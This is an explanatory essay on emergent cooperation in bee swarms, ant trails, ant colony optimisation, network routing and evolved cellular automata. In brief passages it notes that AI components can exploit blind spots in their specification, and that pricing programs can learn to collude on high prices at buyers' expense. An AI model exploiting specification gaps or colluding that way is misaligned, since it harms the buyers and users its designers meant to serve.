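# Emergent cooperation as a way to solve problems, and why wanted group behaviour is hard to reproduce in artificial systems

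## What emergent cooperation is and why designers want it

In emergent cooperation, a group solves a problem together without any member directing the others or having a plan of the result. Biologists have observed it in insect colonies, and since the late twentieth century engineers have tried to reproduce it in computer programs and robots. A honey bee swarm's search for a new nest site is one of the best-studied natural examples.

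In late spring a strong colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, the swarm settles on a branch, and some 10,000 bees need a new home. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in the American Scientist article *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, describe how they choose one. Several hundred scouts search the surroundings and find a dozen or more cavities, while the rest of the swarm sits still to save energy. A scout that finds a usable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, a figure-of-eight run that indicates the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the longer she dances, and after her first visit to an excellent one she can dance a hundred circuits or more. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it in turn. Once 15 or so scouts are at one site at once (about 150 are then visiting it overall), scouts return to the swarm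 and press themselves, vibrating, against the resting bees. The resting bees warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm leaves.

The method works well. On Appledore Island off Maine, which is nearly treeless and so has no natural cavities for bees, the researchers offered swarms five nest boxes, four with 15 litres of room and one with 40. Nearly all the swarms took the large box, although it was never the first that scouts found. Yet hardly any bee compares boxes: most scouts visit only one site, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The comparison happens in the competition for recruits. In the model used in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, reduced here to two sites A and B, support for A changes at the rate

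da/dt = γu − αa + ρua − βab

where a and b are the shares of scouts committed to A and to B, and u is the share still uncommitted. Some uncommitted scouts discover A for themselves (γu), some supporters of A lose interest (αa), and dancers for A win recruits (ρua). Scouts committed to B also deliver stop signals, which send supporters of A back to the uncommitted state (βab). Because the recruitment term grows with a itself, the process has positive feedback: a choice becomes likelier the more often bees have made it. A better site recruits faster, so it usually reaches the threshold first.

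Each scout follows a local rule, which determines how she responds to the little she can perceive. The swarm's choice of the best cavity is emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from the members' interactions although no member carries instructions for it. Self-organisation is the appearance of such order without a leader inside the group or a controller outside it. Rennard (2006), in *Artificiality in Social Sciences*, reports that most authors include both of these absences in their definition of emergence. They also require that describing the result take concepts that don't apply to the parts, such as temperature, which a gas has but a single atom does not. Keeping self-organisation as a separate idea is more useful, because a team of programs under a central coordinator (a program that assigns work to the others or checks it) can also behave in ways that nobody wrote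 down.

Cooperation means that members act so that the group achieves what they would not achieve separately. Coordination means fitting actions together when the members already want the same result. The scouts face a coordination problem, because a bad nest harms every bee in the swarm.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for two different claims. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles of that level. Strong emergence would require new fundamental laws of nature, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of it. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, makes a similar distinction, in which only the weak form is compatible with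 the view that everything is physical.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a stricter definition of the weak kind. A state of a whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts, together with the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means working through the system's history step by step. The example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. Some patterns are easy to foresee. The "glider", a group of five living cells, returns to its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so four steps worked out on paper settle its course on an empty grid for ever. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders in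 all directions, and as far as anyone knows the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. (It stops after 1,103 steps.)

The two definitions of weak emergence cover different things. Gliders are a standard example for Chalmers because they surprise people who know only the rule, but a lone glider hardly qualifies under Bedau's test. Bedau's test is more useful to engineers, because they still need to run the system after its behaviour has stopped surprising them. They have no use for strong emergence, since they can read the rules of a robot or program, and whatever a thousand of them do together follows from those rules and the setting. However, a simulation shows only what happens under the conditions it started from. Bedau concedes that derivations by simulation are full of accidental detail and can be too unstructured for anyone to understand how they work.

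### The case for building from the bottom up

In top-down design, an engineer plans the whole system and gives each part a fixed role. In bottom-up design, the engineer specifies only the local rules and how the parts interact, and the group's behaviour has to emerge from these. Bottom-up design attracts designers because it has four advantages, though each comes with a drawback.

A group without a leader has no single point of failure. Fromm (2005), in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, describes the planned machine as reliable but brittle, because one defect can stop the whole machine unless it has spare parts. A swarm that loses a scout still has several hundred others. But in a group with no centre, nobody is in a position to notice that the whole group is going wrong. The positive feedback that brings bees to agreement can spread a mistake just as fast. Fromm observes that when all members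 decide by watching one another, the group may fail to pool what its members know, and a small fluctuation can grow into a bubble or a crash.

Such groups can also grow without redesign, because a rule about what is nearby does not depend on the size of the group. But the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of members, from 45 pairs among ten members to 4,950 among a hundred, so good behaviour in a small trial is weak evidence that a large group will behave well.

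The members of a cooperating group can be very simple. Many ant species gather their dead into piles. Rennard describes a model by the biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues in which virtual ants do the same using two formulas. An ant picks up a corpse with probability (k₁/(k₁ + f))² and puts one down with probability (f/(k₂ + f))², where f is the density of corpses it has recently met and k₁ and k₂ are constants. When f is zero, the ant always picks up and never puts down. When f equals k₁, it picks up one time in four. The ants therefore move isolated corpses to crowded places, and piles form even though no ant has a concept of a pile.

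Groups of simple parts are often slow, and they cannot respond to anything their rule does not cover. One swarm that Seeley and colleagues filmed took 16 hours of dancing over three days to choose one of 11 sites. In another experiment, they set out five good nest boxes side by side instead of one. The scouts spread out among the boxes, so it took far longer for enough of them to gather at any one box. Take-off came after 442 minutes on average instead of 196, and all four swarms tested were slower with five boxes. A coordinator that could add up the scouts at all five boxes would have avoided this delay.

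Finally, designers hope that emergent cooperation can handle tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a full specification of a component's ideal behaviour could itself be used as the program. People turn to AI when they want solutions they did not foresee. The freedom to find such solutions also lets a system exploit blind spots in its specification. Where the blind spots of two components overlap, the components may interact in ways that neither designer considered.

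### The local-to-global problem

Finding out what group behaviour a set of local rules produces is easy, since one can always run the system and look. The local-to-global problem is the reverse task of finding local rules that produce a chosen group behaviour. Altmann and colleagues write that designers can simulate the outcome of joint actions but cannot work back from a joint goal to the right individual actions.

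Guessing group behaviour from individual preferences is also unreliable. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in 1971 with a model of housing segregation, which Rennard describes. Agents of two colours live on a grid. An agent with six to eight neighbours stays put if at least three share its colour; with three to five neighbours it needs two, and with two neighbours it needs one. All of them are content in a mixed district, many even as a local minority, and Schelling began with a mixed arrangement in which no agent had a reason to move. A slight disturbance was enough to start a chain of moves that led almost inevitably to segregation, the opposite of what someone who knew only the preferences would have predicted.

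Altmann and colleagues express the gap as a formula. Let F be a yes-or-no test of whether some behaviour meets the specification, let π₁ to πₙ be the policies of the single agents (their rules for choosing actions), and let π be what they do together. The system has an emergent property when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

that is, when the verdict on the group differs from the verdict "every member passes". They trace unwanted cases to two approximations. The designer first splits a goal for the whole into goals for the members, and usually loses something on the way. Then programming or training yields members that meet even these partial goals only most of the time.

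Their two test worlds are small enough to isolate the first loss. In one, two agents start on either side of a narrow passage and each has to reach a target beyond it. In the other, they collect coins, and one agent starts equally far from two of them, so it chooses effectively at random. Each agent works out its behaviour without taking the other into account. Each plan is sensible on its own, but the plans interfere when carried out together, and performance drops noticeably both for agents that plan and for agents that learn by trial and error.

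### Shared goals and conflicting interests

Groups fail to cooperate for two different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. In the passage and coin worlds, nobody gains from the failure. Coordinating would suit all the members, but they don't manage it.

People can fail in this way at a task where ants succeed. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had both species move an awkwardly shaped load through a tight space, with the puzzle scaled to each species. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups of ants did much better than single ants. Single people also did better than single ants, but when the researchers restricted a group of people to roughly the communication ants have, the group did worse than people working alone. With free communication, a group performed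 about as well as its average member. The researchers' explanation is that people preferred to join the consensus rather than follow their own considered opinion, so the group always tried the most obvious moves first. Everyone wanted to get the load through the gap, but they might have done better with other ways of combining their judgements.

Better communication does much less where interests conflict. A social dilemma is a situation in which each member gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The basic case is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent, which is to cooperate with the other suspect, or testify against the other, which is to defect. With higher numbers standing for better outcomes, the payoffs to one suspect are usually these:

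| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting brings a suspect 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore better in either case, and two suspects who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection, unlike mutual cooperation, is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Taking turns exploiting each other would bring the suspects an average of 2.5 each, which is still less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

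In such a situation, cooperation means giving up some individual benefit for a shared gain. Even if the suspects talked and reached an agreement, each would still do better by breaking it. Changing the outcome requires changing the payoffs or making the players meet again. An engineer who mistakes a conflict of interests for poor coordination will have the agents exchange more messages and see little improvement.

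### Nitschke's review and the word "desirable"

Desirable group behaviour is common in biology, as the bees show. It is hard to reproduce in artificial systems because undesirable behaviour may emerge instead, as it does in the passage and coin worlds. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2005), the computer scientist Geoff Nitschke surveyed attempts to produce cooperation in artificial life, swarm systems, pursuit games in which several hunters must catch an evader, and RoboCup, a football competition for robots. He concluded that the research was held back because it lacked work with agents that have bodies and act in real surroundings, and because design methods inspired by biology were still at an early stage. But he saw considerable potential in the approach wherever many interacting components must together perform "unanticipated global tasks".

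The mechanisms behind cooperation also needed more analysis. According to Nitschke, the mathematical and experimental tools of the time had explained them only in part, and only in abstract systems, so it was unclear whether the behaviour would transfer to the physical world. To judge whether the approach is useful, researchers need common benchmarks, because results from unrelated tasks are weak evidence of which method is better. They also need comparisons with conventional solutions, because a group that is hard to predict is worth using only if it has some advantage over a planned system.

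The word "desirable" does not specify for whom. If both prisoners stay silent, they have cooperated, and the prosecutor has lost a case. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high cooperate to their owners' profit and at the buyers' expense. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, warn that good behaviour of the components does not always add up to good behaviour of the system. They would judge the effects at the level of the whole, by the goal of the wider system of people and machines, but someone still has to decide what that goal is. In the formula of Altmann and colleagues, the goal is already fixed in the test F, which represents what the designer or the user wants and includes the buyers' interests only if someone adds them.

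## Ant trails and the search algorithm built on them

Like the scouts of a bee swarm, the members of an ant colony share a goal, but ants can coordinate without meeting. In many species, a foraging ant leaves a trail of pheromone, a chemical that other ants can smell, and later ants tend to follow it. This is an example of stigmergy, indirect communication through changes that members make to a shared environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build.

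In a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues describe how *Macrotermes* termites build pillars. Workers carry soil pellets soaked in pheromone and at first drop them at random. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its smell attracts more workers, who add more pellets and so strengthen the smell. If there are too few builders, the pheromone disperses between visits and the pellets stay scattered. The termites follow the same rule in both cases, and only the size of the group differs. Because the heap prompts the next step, any worker can continue what another began. Software agents that coordinate through shared files rely on the same principle.

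### The double-bridge experiments

In the late 1980s, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues in Brussels studied how Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) follow trails. They connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that split into two branches and then rejoined, so each ant had to choose a branch on the way out and again on the way back.

When the branches were equally long, most of the ants usually took the same one. Von Thienen (2016), in *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants*, reports that more than 80% of the ants used one branch in 10 of 26 runs, and more than 80% used the other in 13 runs. By chance, a few more ants had taken one branch, and their trail attracted others that strengthened it further, creating positive feedback.

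Deneubourg's group published a formula for these choices in 1990. If A ants have already used one branch and B ants the other, the next ant takes the first branch with probability

P = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

The constant k stands for the attraction of an unmarked branch, so a large k means that many ants must pass before the trail has much effect. The exponent n determines how sharply ants respond to a difference between the trails. The group set k to 20 and n to 2. If 10 ants have used one branch and 5 the other, the next ant chooses the busier branch with a probability of 30²/(30² + 25²) = 0.59. At 100 and 50 ants, the probability rises to 120²/(120² + 70²) = 0.75. The busier branch has had twice the traffic in both cases, but the preference is stronger in the second because k is smaller relative to the number of ants.

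Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) reported in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* that when one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80% of the ants used the short branch in 13 of 14 runs. No ant had to compare the lengths. In a simulation that von Thienen uses, the short branch is 20 steps long and the long branch 40, so the first ants on the short branch reach the food 20 steps before those on the long one. Until the others arrive, only the short branch smells of pheromone at the food end, and ants setting off for home prefer it. They add to its trail and draw more ants from the nest onto it.

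This explanation has held up better than the formula. Even with k and n chosen to fit the experiments, only about 66% of simulated colonies put more than 80% of their traffic on the short branch, compared with 93% of real colonies. Von Thienen measured how Argentine ants respond to known amounts of pheromone and obtained an exponent of 1.06 instead of 2. With the measured values in the formula, the share of simulated colonies fell to 44%. A different response function, taken from research on perception, raised it to 72% when the simulated ants also laid four times as much pheromone on the way home as on the way out. Real ants also lay more on the way home. Further assumptions brought the share to 89%.

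Much of the new function's advantage came from ants that ignored the trail. When only one branch carries pheromone, about 14% of the ants take the other branch under the new function, compared with about 4% under the old formula. When the first ant happened to choose the long branch, 51% of the simulated colonies still ended up on the short branch under the new function, compared with 26% under the old formula. When von Thienen removed the tendency to take the unmarked branch, none of these colonies ended up on the short branch.

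The exponent determines what the group does in the long run. Le Goff and Soulier (2017) set out the mathematics in *Parameter Estimation of a Two-Colored Urn Model Class*. With an exponent above 1, all ants eventually use the same branch. Below 1, the traffic eventually splits evenly, and at exactly 1 it settles at a proportion that varies at random from one run to the next. The researchers sent 100 Argentine ants one at a time through a fork, with no food present, and repeated this 50 times. Their two estimates of the exponent were 1.07 and 1.10, but both margins of error extended below 1. A clear preference for one branch seemed to develop in fewer than ten of the 50 trials. A small change in the local rule can therefore reverse the group's behaviour, and even careful measurements of the ants may not show which behaviour to expect.

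### Wrong paths and ant mills

The feedback that leads a colony to the short branch can also keep it on the long one. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) describes 18 runs in which the ants had only the long branch for 30 minutes before the short one became available. The colonies kept using the long branch because it already had a strong trail, and the pheromone of Argentine ants lasts too long for that trail to fade and let them switch.

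The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, copes better with branches of unequal length. An ant in the middle of a long detour often notices that she is heading almost at right angles to her goal, and turns back. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared mathematical models with laboratory data and concluded that these U-turns contribute far more to the choice of the shorter path than trail-laying in both directions. The colony does better because individual ants know something about the goal that the trail does not contain.

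The most extreme failure of trail following occurs in army ants. If a group of foragers loses contact with the main column, the ants can end up following one another in a closed loop, called an ant mill. Every ant that passes reinforces the trail, which makes the loop harder to leave. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) analyses one such mill in Panama. In a description quoted by the New Statesman, the biologist Frédéric Delsuc says the ants run in a dense circle "until they all die from exhaustion". He adds that mills also form in the laboratory, where the ants settle on a random direction after a period of disorder.

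Some mills break up before the whole group dies. One in British Guiana was about 370 metres around and was still turning on its second morning, and by then many ants had dropped the larvae they were carrying. It broke up when an exhausted ant strayed from the circle and others followed her scent. As in von Thienen's simulations, the group escaped because one member did not follow the rule.

### Ant colony optimisation

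In the early 1990s the Italian computer scientist Marco Dorigo turned ants' trail-laying into a search method called ant colony optimisation. *Ant colony optimization* (Dorigo, 2007) describes it as a general scheme for finding approximate solutions to difficult optimisation problems. The programmer first restates the problem as a search for the best path through a network. Simulated ants then build solutions piece by piece, with numbers attached to parts of the network in place of pheromone.

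The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours when distances are the same in both directions. That makes 181,440 tours for ten cities and about 60 million billion for twenty, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. The simplest version of the algorithm, as Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz present it, works as follows:

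1. Every direct connection between two cities, called an edge, receives the same small amount of pheromone. The program places a number of ants in randomly chosen cities.
2. Each ant builds a complete tour and keeps a list of the cities it has yet to visit. From city i it moves to city j on this list with probability pᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢₗ, where the weight of an edge is wᵢⱼ = (τᵢⱼ)^α × (1/dᵢⱼ)^β and the sum runs over all the cities l still on the list. Here τ is the pheromone on the edge and d its length, while α and β determine how much each of them counts.
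3. When all the ants have finished, the program updates each edge by τᵢⱼ ← (1 − ρ)τᵢⱼ + Σₖ Δτᵢⱼᵏ. The first term is evaporation at the rate ρ. In the second, each ant k adds Q/Lₖ to every edge it used, where Lₖ is the length of its tour and Q is a constant. Shorter tours therefore leave more pheromone.
4. The program repeats steps 1 to 3, keeping the pheromone from one round to the next, until a tour is good enough or time runs out.

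Four cities, A to D, are enough to show the effect. Suppose AB and CD are 2 kilometres long, BC and AD are 3, and AC and BD are 4, so the three possible tours are 10, 12 and 14 kilometres long. Let α and β be 1, let half the pheromone evaporate in each round, let Q be 6, and let every edge start with 1 unit of pheromone. An ant in A gives B a weight of 1/2, D a weight of 1/3 and C a weight of 1/4, so it goes to B with probability 0.46, to D with 0.31 and to C with 0.23.

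Say that one ant happens to make the tour A–B–C–D–A, which is 10 kilometres long, and another makes A–B–D–C–A, which is 12. The first adds 0.6 units to each edge it used and the second adds 0.5:

| Edge | Length (km) | Left after evaporation | Deposited | New pheromone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AB** | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| **CD** | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| **BC** | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| **AD** | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
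| **AC** | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **BD** | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the next round, an ant in A goes to B with probability 0.56 instead of 0.46. If it does, it continues to C, as the best tour requires, with probability 0.59 instead of 0.57. One round changes little, but the changes accumulate. Edges that occur in many good tours, such as AB and CD, gain the most.

Artificial ants have advantages over real ones. They remember where they have been, they can tell how far away the next city is, and they lay pheromone only once they know the length of the whole tour. With β set to 0, they would choose by pheromone alone, as the real ants at the bridge do, but Bonabeau and colleagues report that the algorithm works better when distance counts too. They also write that programmers found it essential to make pheromone evaporate faster than is biologically plausible. Otherwise the program would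 get stuck on a longer route, as the colonies that stayed on the long branch did.

### Premature convergence and the convergence proofs

Evaporation does not fully solve this problem. If early tours happen to share a poor edge, the ants may reinforce it until they all make the same mediocre tour, which is called premature convergence or stagnation. Suppose in the four-city example both ants make the 12-kilometre tour in each of the first ten rounds. The pheromone on BD rises to almost 2 units, while the pheromone on the unused edge BC halves each round and falls to about 0.001. An ant that has come from A to B now has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of choosing C next. The better tour remains possible because the pheromone on BC never reaches zero, but the ants are very unlikely to take it.

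Thomas Stützle and Holger Hoos addressed this in the late 1990s with the MAX–MIN Ant System, which keeps the pheromone on every edge between a lower and an upper bound. In the example, an upper bound of 2 and a lower bound of 0.1 would raise the chance of choosing C from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 16. Their system also starts every edge at the upper bound, so that the first few tours make little difference, and lets only the best ant deposit pheromone. However, the lower bound causes ants to keep making poor choices after they have found good ones. If an ant has a 5% chance of leaving the favoured tour at each of 18 choices, it reproduces the whole tour only 40% of the time.

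The lower bound also makes it possible to prove that the algorithm converges. Walter Gutjahr published a first convergence proof for a variant of the method in 2000, and Stützle and Dorigo gave a short one for a wider class in 2002. In the short proof, pheromone cannot fall below some positive value, so every permitted step has a probability of at least p > 0, and an ant builds any given tour, including the best one, with a probability of at least q = pⁿ. The chance that N successive tours all miss the best one is then at most (1 − q)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows, so the program will almost certainly find the best tour if it has unlimited time.

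This is a weak guarantee, since picking tours at random has it as well. It also allows for extremely long searches. A tour of twenty cities involves 18 real choices (the last city is forced), so if p is 1 in 100, the average wait could be as long as 10³⁶ tours. The program also cannot recognise the best tour when an ant finds it. With a fixed lower bound, the program can keep a record of the best tour, but the ants do not settle on it. Gutjahr proved that they do if the lower bound declines slowly enough, but the required rate may be far too slow for practical use. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works well.

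### Comparisons with other solvers

The most direct test of cooperation is to run the same ants without it. Dorigo and Luca Gambardella did this in 1997 with an improved version of the algorithm called Ant Colony System. On a problem with ten cities, they compared cooperating ants with ants that could not detect pheromone and searched by distance alone. Both groups had four ants and the same computing time. The cooperating ants always found the best tour within 300 milliseconds, while the others had not found it after 800. However, the non-cooperating ants were ahead for the first 150 milliseconds, because updating the trails takes time and helps only once the trails contain useful information. The experiment shows that the pheromone helps, but a conventional solver can easily solve a problem with ten cities.

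Competing with the best conventional methods is much harder. Bonabeau and colleagues call the simplest version of the algorithm a proof of concept that performs poorly on large problems. They compared an improved version with efficient implementations of three general methods: a genetic algorithm, which breeds new tours from good ones, and two methods that repeatedly improve a tour by small changes. The improved ant algorithm was always among the best. But its improvements included extra pheromone for the best tour and its own local search, which tests small changes to the ants' tours, such as swapping two cities. It is hard to tell from such a hybrid's results how much the ants' cooperation contributed, and rewarding the best tour requires a central program to compare all of them.

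Conventional solvers then moved ahead on the travelling salesman problem. In 2000 Keld Helsgaun published an implementation of the Lin–Kernighan method, which improves a tour by exchanging several edges at a time. It found the shortest tour for every test problem with a known solution that Helsgaun could obtain. In 2006 the exact solver Concorde, which can also prove that no shorter tour exists, solved a problem with 85,900 points. For a standard travelling salesman problem, there is little reason to choose an ant algorithm over these programs.

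The method did better on some related problems. In 2000 Bonabeau and colleagues considered it the best available heuristic (a method that finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best) for the sequential ordering problem, in which some stops must come before others. They also considered it the best for real-world cases of the quadratic assignment problem, where the aim is to place facilities with heavy traffic between them close together. It was also among the most competitive methods for vehicle routing, and a company in Italian-speaking Switzerland was using it to route petrol trucks.

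Ant algorithms did worse than other heuristics, however, on problems generated uniformly at random. Pheromone accumulates on pieces that many good solutions share, such as AB and CD in the four-city example. In a random problem, many pieces are about equally likely to belong to a good solution, so the trails cannot distinguish between them. Many practical problems have more structure, but an engineer needs to know whether a particular problem does before expecting an ant algorithm to do well.

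Recent versions use neural networks to guide the ants. Typically, a network trained on many example problems estimates how promising each edge is, and this estimate replaces or supplements the rule that shorter edges are better. The ants then search as before, and their pheromone corrects the estimates for the problem at hand. *NeuFACO* (2025) applies neural guidance to the travelling salesman problem. *Beyond Static Priors* (2026) targets large problems and replaces fixed estimates with guidance that changes during the search.

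Neural guidance moves knowledge from the trail into a network that its designers have trained beforehand, so a better result for the whole system does not show that the ants cooperate better. To measure that, one would have to repeat Dorigo and Gambardella's test on the guided ants, running them once with pheromone and once without.

### Changing networks

Ant algorithms have a clearer advantage when the problem changes while the program is running. If a road on the best route closes, a solver that delivers only that route may have to start again, but an ant algorithm still has weaker trails that preserve parts of alternative solutions, and the ants can quickly reinforce them.

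Routing in communications networks is such a problem. Data travel in packets from one switching station to the next, and each station has a routing table that determines where to send a packet for a given destination. Traffic fluctuates and stations fail, so the best route keeps changing. In ant colony routing, small agents travel through the network alongside the data and strengthen the table entries for their routes, more if they moved freely and less if they met congestion. All entries also weaken regularly, as pheromone does when it evaporates, so old information loses its influence. No central program has to track the state of the whole network. This makes routing closer to the natural model than the travelling salesman program, in which all the ants run on one computer and the pheromone is a table in its memory.

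The best-known ant-based routing algorithm is AntNet, which Gianni Di Caro and Dorigo published in 1998. Bonabeau and colleagues reproduce a test on a simulated network with the layout of NSFNET, an early backbone of the American internet. The network was already busy when a 120-second surge of traffic saturated it. AntNet delivered as much data as the best of its five competitors, including the official internet routing algorithm of the time, and its packets arrived much faster. Overall, ant-based routing appeared to do better than widely used algorithms, especially when traffic varied strongly.

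All of these results came from simulations, and Bonabeau and colleagues wrote that intensive real-world testing would be useful. The only evidence of practical use they cited was news articles reporting that British Telecom and MCI-Worldcom had adopted algorithms based on ant colonies.

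## Cellular automata that must take a majority vote

The designers of ant algorithms could start from a local rule that already worked in nature. Most tasks offer no such rule, so designers have to find one themselves. Density classification is a standard test of how hard that is. The members of the group have no conflicting interests and there is no noise, so any failure comes from the rule itself. Packard first formulated the problem in 1988, according to *A note on the Density Classification Problem in Two Dimensions*.

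The members are the cells of a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a simpler relative of the Game of Life. The cells form a ring, and each is in state 0 or 1. All cells update at the same time. A table shared by all cells determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its nearest neighbours. Every cell must end in the state that most cells started in. The number of cells is odd, so ties are impossible.

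An ordinary program solves this by counting the 1s. But in the usual test, the ring has 149 cells, and each cell can read only its own state and those of the three neighbours on each side. No cell has a special position from which it could organise the others.

### Why copying the local majority fails

The obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority state among seven cells: itself and its three nearest neighbours on each side. This soon removes isolated 0s and 1s, but leaves solid blocks that never change. A cell at the edge of a long block of 1s has four 1s and three 0s in its neighbourhood, so it stays at 1, and the cell across the border likewise stays at 0. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das tested this rule on 10,000 random starts for each of three ring sizes and measured an accuracy of zero for all three.

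The cells at a border have no information about which of the two blocks is longer. A better rule has to carry that information across the ring, even though each cell passes on only a 0 or a 1 at each step.

### The search for better rules

Seven cells with two states each can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and the table needs an entry for each pattern. This allows 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to test. Random sampling is not much help either. *Fitness Landscape of the Cellular Automata Majority Problem* (Verel, Collard and colleagues, 2007) reports a random sample of 4,000 rules, of which 3,979 scored zero. The paper also examines rules that give the same answer for almost every start and are therefore right half the time. About 72% of the single-entry changes to these rules made no measurable difference, so a search has little indication of which change to make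 next.

Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin devised the best-known handmade rule in 1978 to study reliable computation, before the majority task existed. A cell in state 0 adopts the majority state among itself, its nearest neighbour on the left and the third cell to its left. A cell in state 1 does the same with the corresponding cells on its right. Verel and colleagues measured the rule's accuracy at 81.5% on 149 cells.

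Crutchfield and colleagues wanted to know whether a genetic algorithm could find such rules without human insight. They wrote each rule as a string of 128 bits and began with 100 random strings. In every generation, the program tested each rule on 100 starting patterns and gave credit for a pattern only if all cells ended in the correct state. It kept the best 20 rules and filled the other 80 places by combining pairs of these and flipping a few bits at random. The researchers carried out 300 runs of 100 generations each.

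In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer for almost every starting pattern. In 280 runs, the algorithm produced block-expansion rules. One such rule turns the whole ring to 1s unless it contains a block of at least eight 0s, in which case the 0s spread everywhere. Long blocks of 0s are more common when 0s are in the majority, so this rule is often right, but its cells never compare distant parts of the ring. Only nine runs produced rules that make such comparisons.

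Block expansion did well during evolution because most of the starts were easy. Their share of 1s was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and typical block-expanding rules classified about 90% of them correctly. For the final test, the researchers set each cell to 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. On 149 cells, about two-thirds of such starts have between 69 and 80 cells set to 1, and the rules' accuracy fell to around 60%. On larger rings it fell almost to chance, because a long run of 0s becomes likely whichever state has the majority. About a quarter of random starts on 149 cells contain a run of eight 0s, compared with about 86% on 999 cells.

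Two other groups improved the search. David Andre, Forrest Bennett and John Koza used genetic programming, which evolves small programs that generate the table. Crutchfield and colleagues estimate that this took about 2,500 times as much computing as their own runs. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack used coevolution, in which the test starts change along with the rules. Their program favoured starts that best distinguished good rules from bad ones, so the tests became harder as the rules improved. The table shows the accuracy of individual evolved rules on random starts:

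| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genetic algorithm, block expansion** | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| **Genetic algorithm, best rule** | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| **Genetic programming** | 82.8% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| **Coevolution** | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

The extra computing used to evolve the genetic-programming rule gave it an advantage on rings of 149 cells, but not on rings of 999. The coevolved rule also loses accuracy faster than the handmade rule does as the ring gets larger. Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, later reported a few thousand rules that beat the previous best.

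### How the evolved rules carry information

The best rule from the genetic algorithm uses moving boundaries to compare the lengths of blocks. Within a few steps the ring forms blocks of 0s and 1s, much as it does under the local majority rule. Where a block of 1s has a block of 0s to its right, the boundary between them stays still. Where the 0s are on the left, a zone of alternating 0s and 1s opens between the blocks and grows by one cell per step in both directions. Both blocks shrink at the same speed, so the shorter one disappears first.

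Suppose the ring has settled into one block of 69 0s and one of 80 1s. After about 69 steps, the left edge of the alternating zone has crossed the block of 0s and hits the stationary boundary at its far end. By then, eleven 1s remain. The collision creates a new boundary that moves right at three cells per step, with 1s filling in behind it. The right edge of the zone is 138 cells ahead and moves at one cell per step, so the gap closes at two cells per step. After another 69 steps, the zone is gone and every cell is in state 1.

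With more blocks, two of these fast boundaries can collide and leave a new stationary boundary. Its position shifts in proportion to the difference in length between the two blocks it replaces, so this difference still affects the comparison between the next, larger blocks.

Nobody designed this method, and it is not apparent from the 128 table entries. Crutchfield and colleagues worked it out afterwards by erasing the regular regions (all 0s, all 1s and alternating) from pictures of the ring's history, which left only the boundaries. They catalogued six types of boundary, with their speeds and the results of their collisions. To test the explanation, they built a model that tracked only these boundaries. It predicted an accuracy of 77.5%, the same as the real rule's. For five of the rule's ancestors, the model's predictions were off by at most about six percentage points.

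The ancestors also show how the method arose. The alternating pattern was present by generation 8, but disabling it then left accuracy unchanged. By generation 17, disabling it lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. One type of boundary still drifted to the right, which gave blocks of 1s an unfair advantage. In generation 18, that boundary stayed in place, and accuracy rose to 69.1%.

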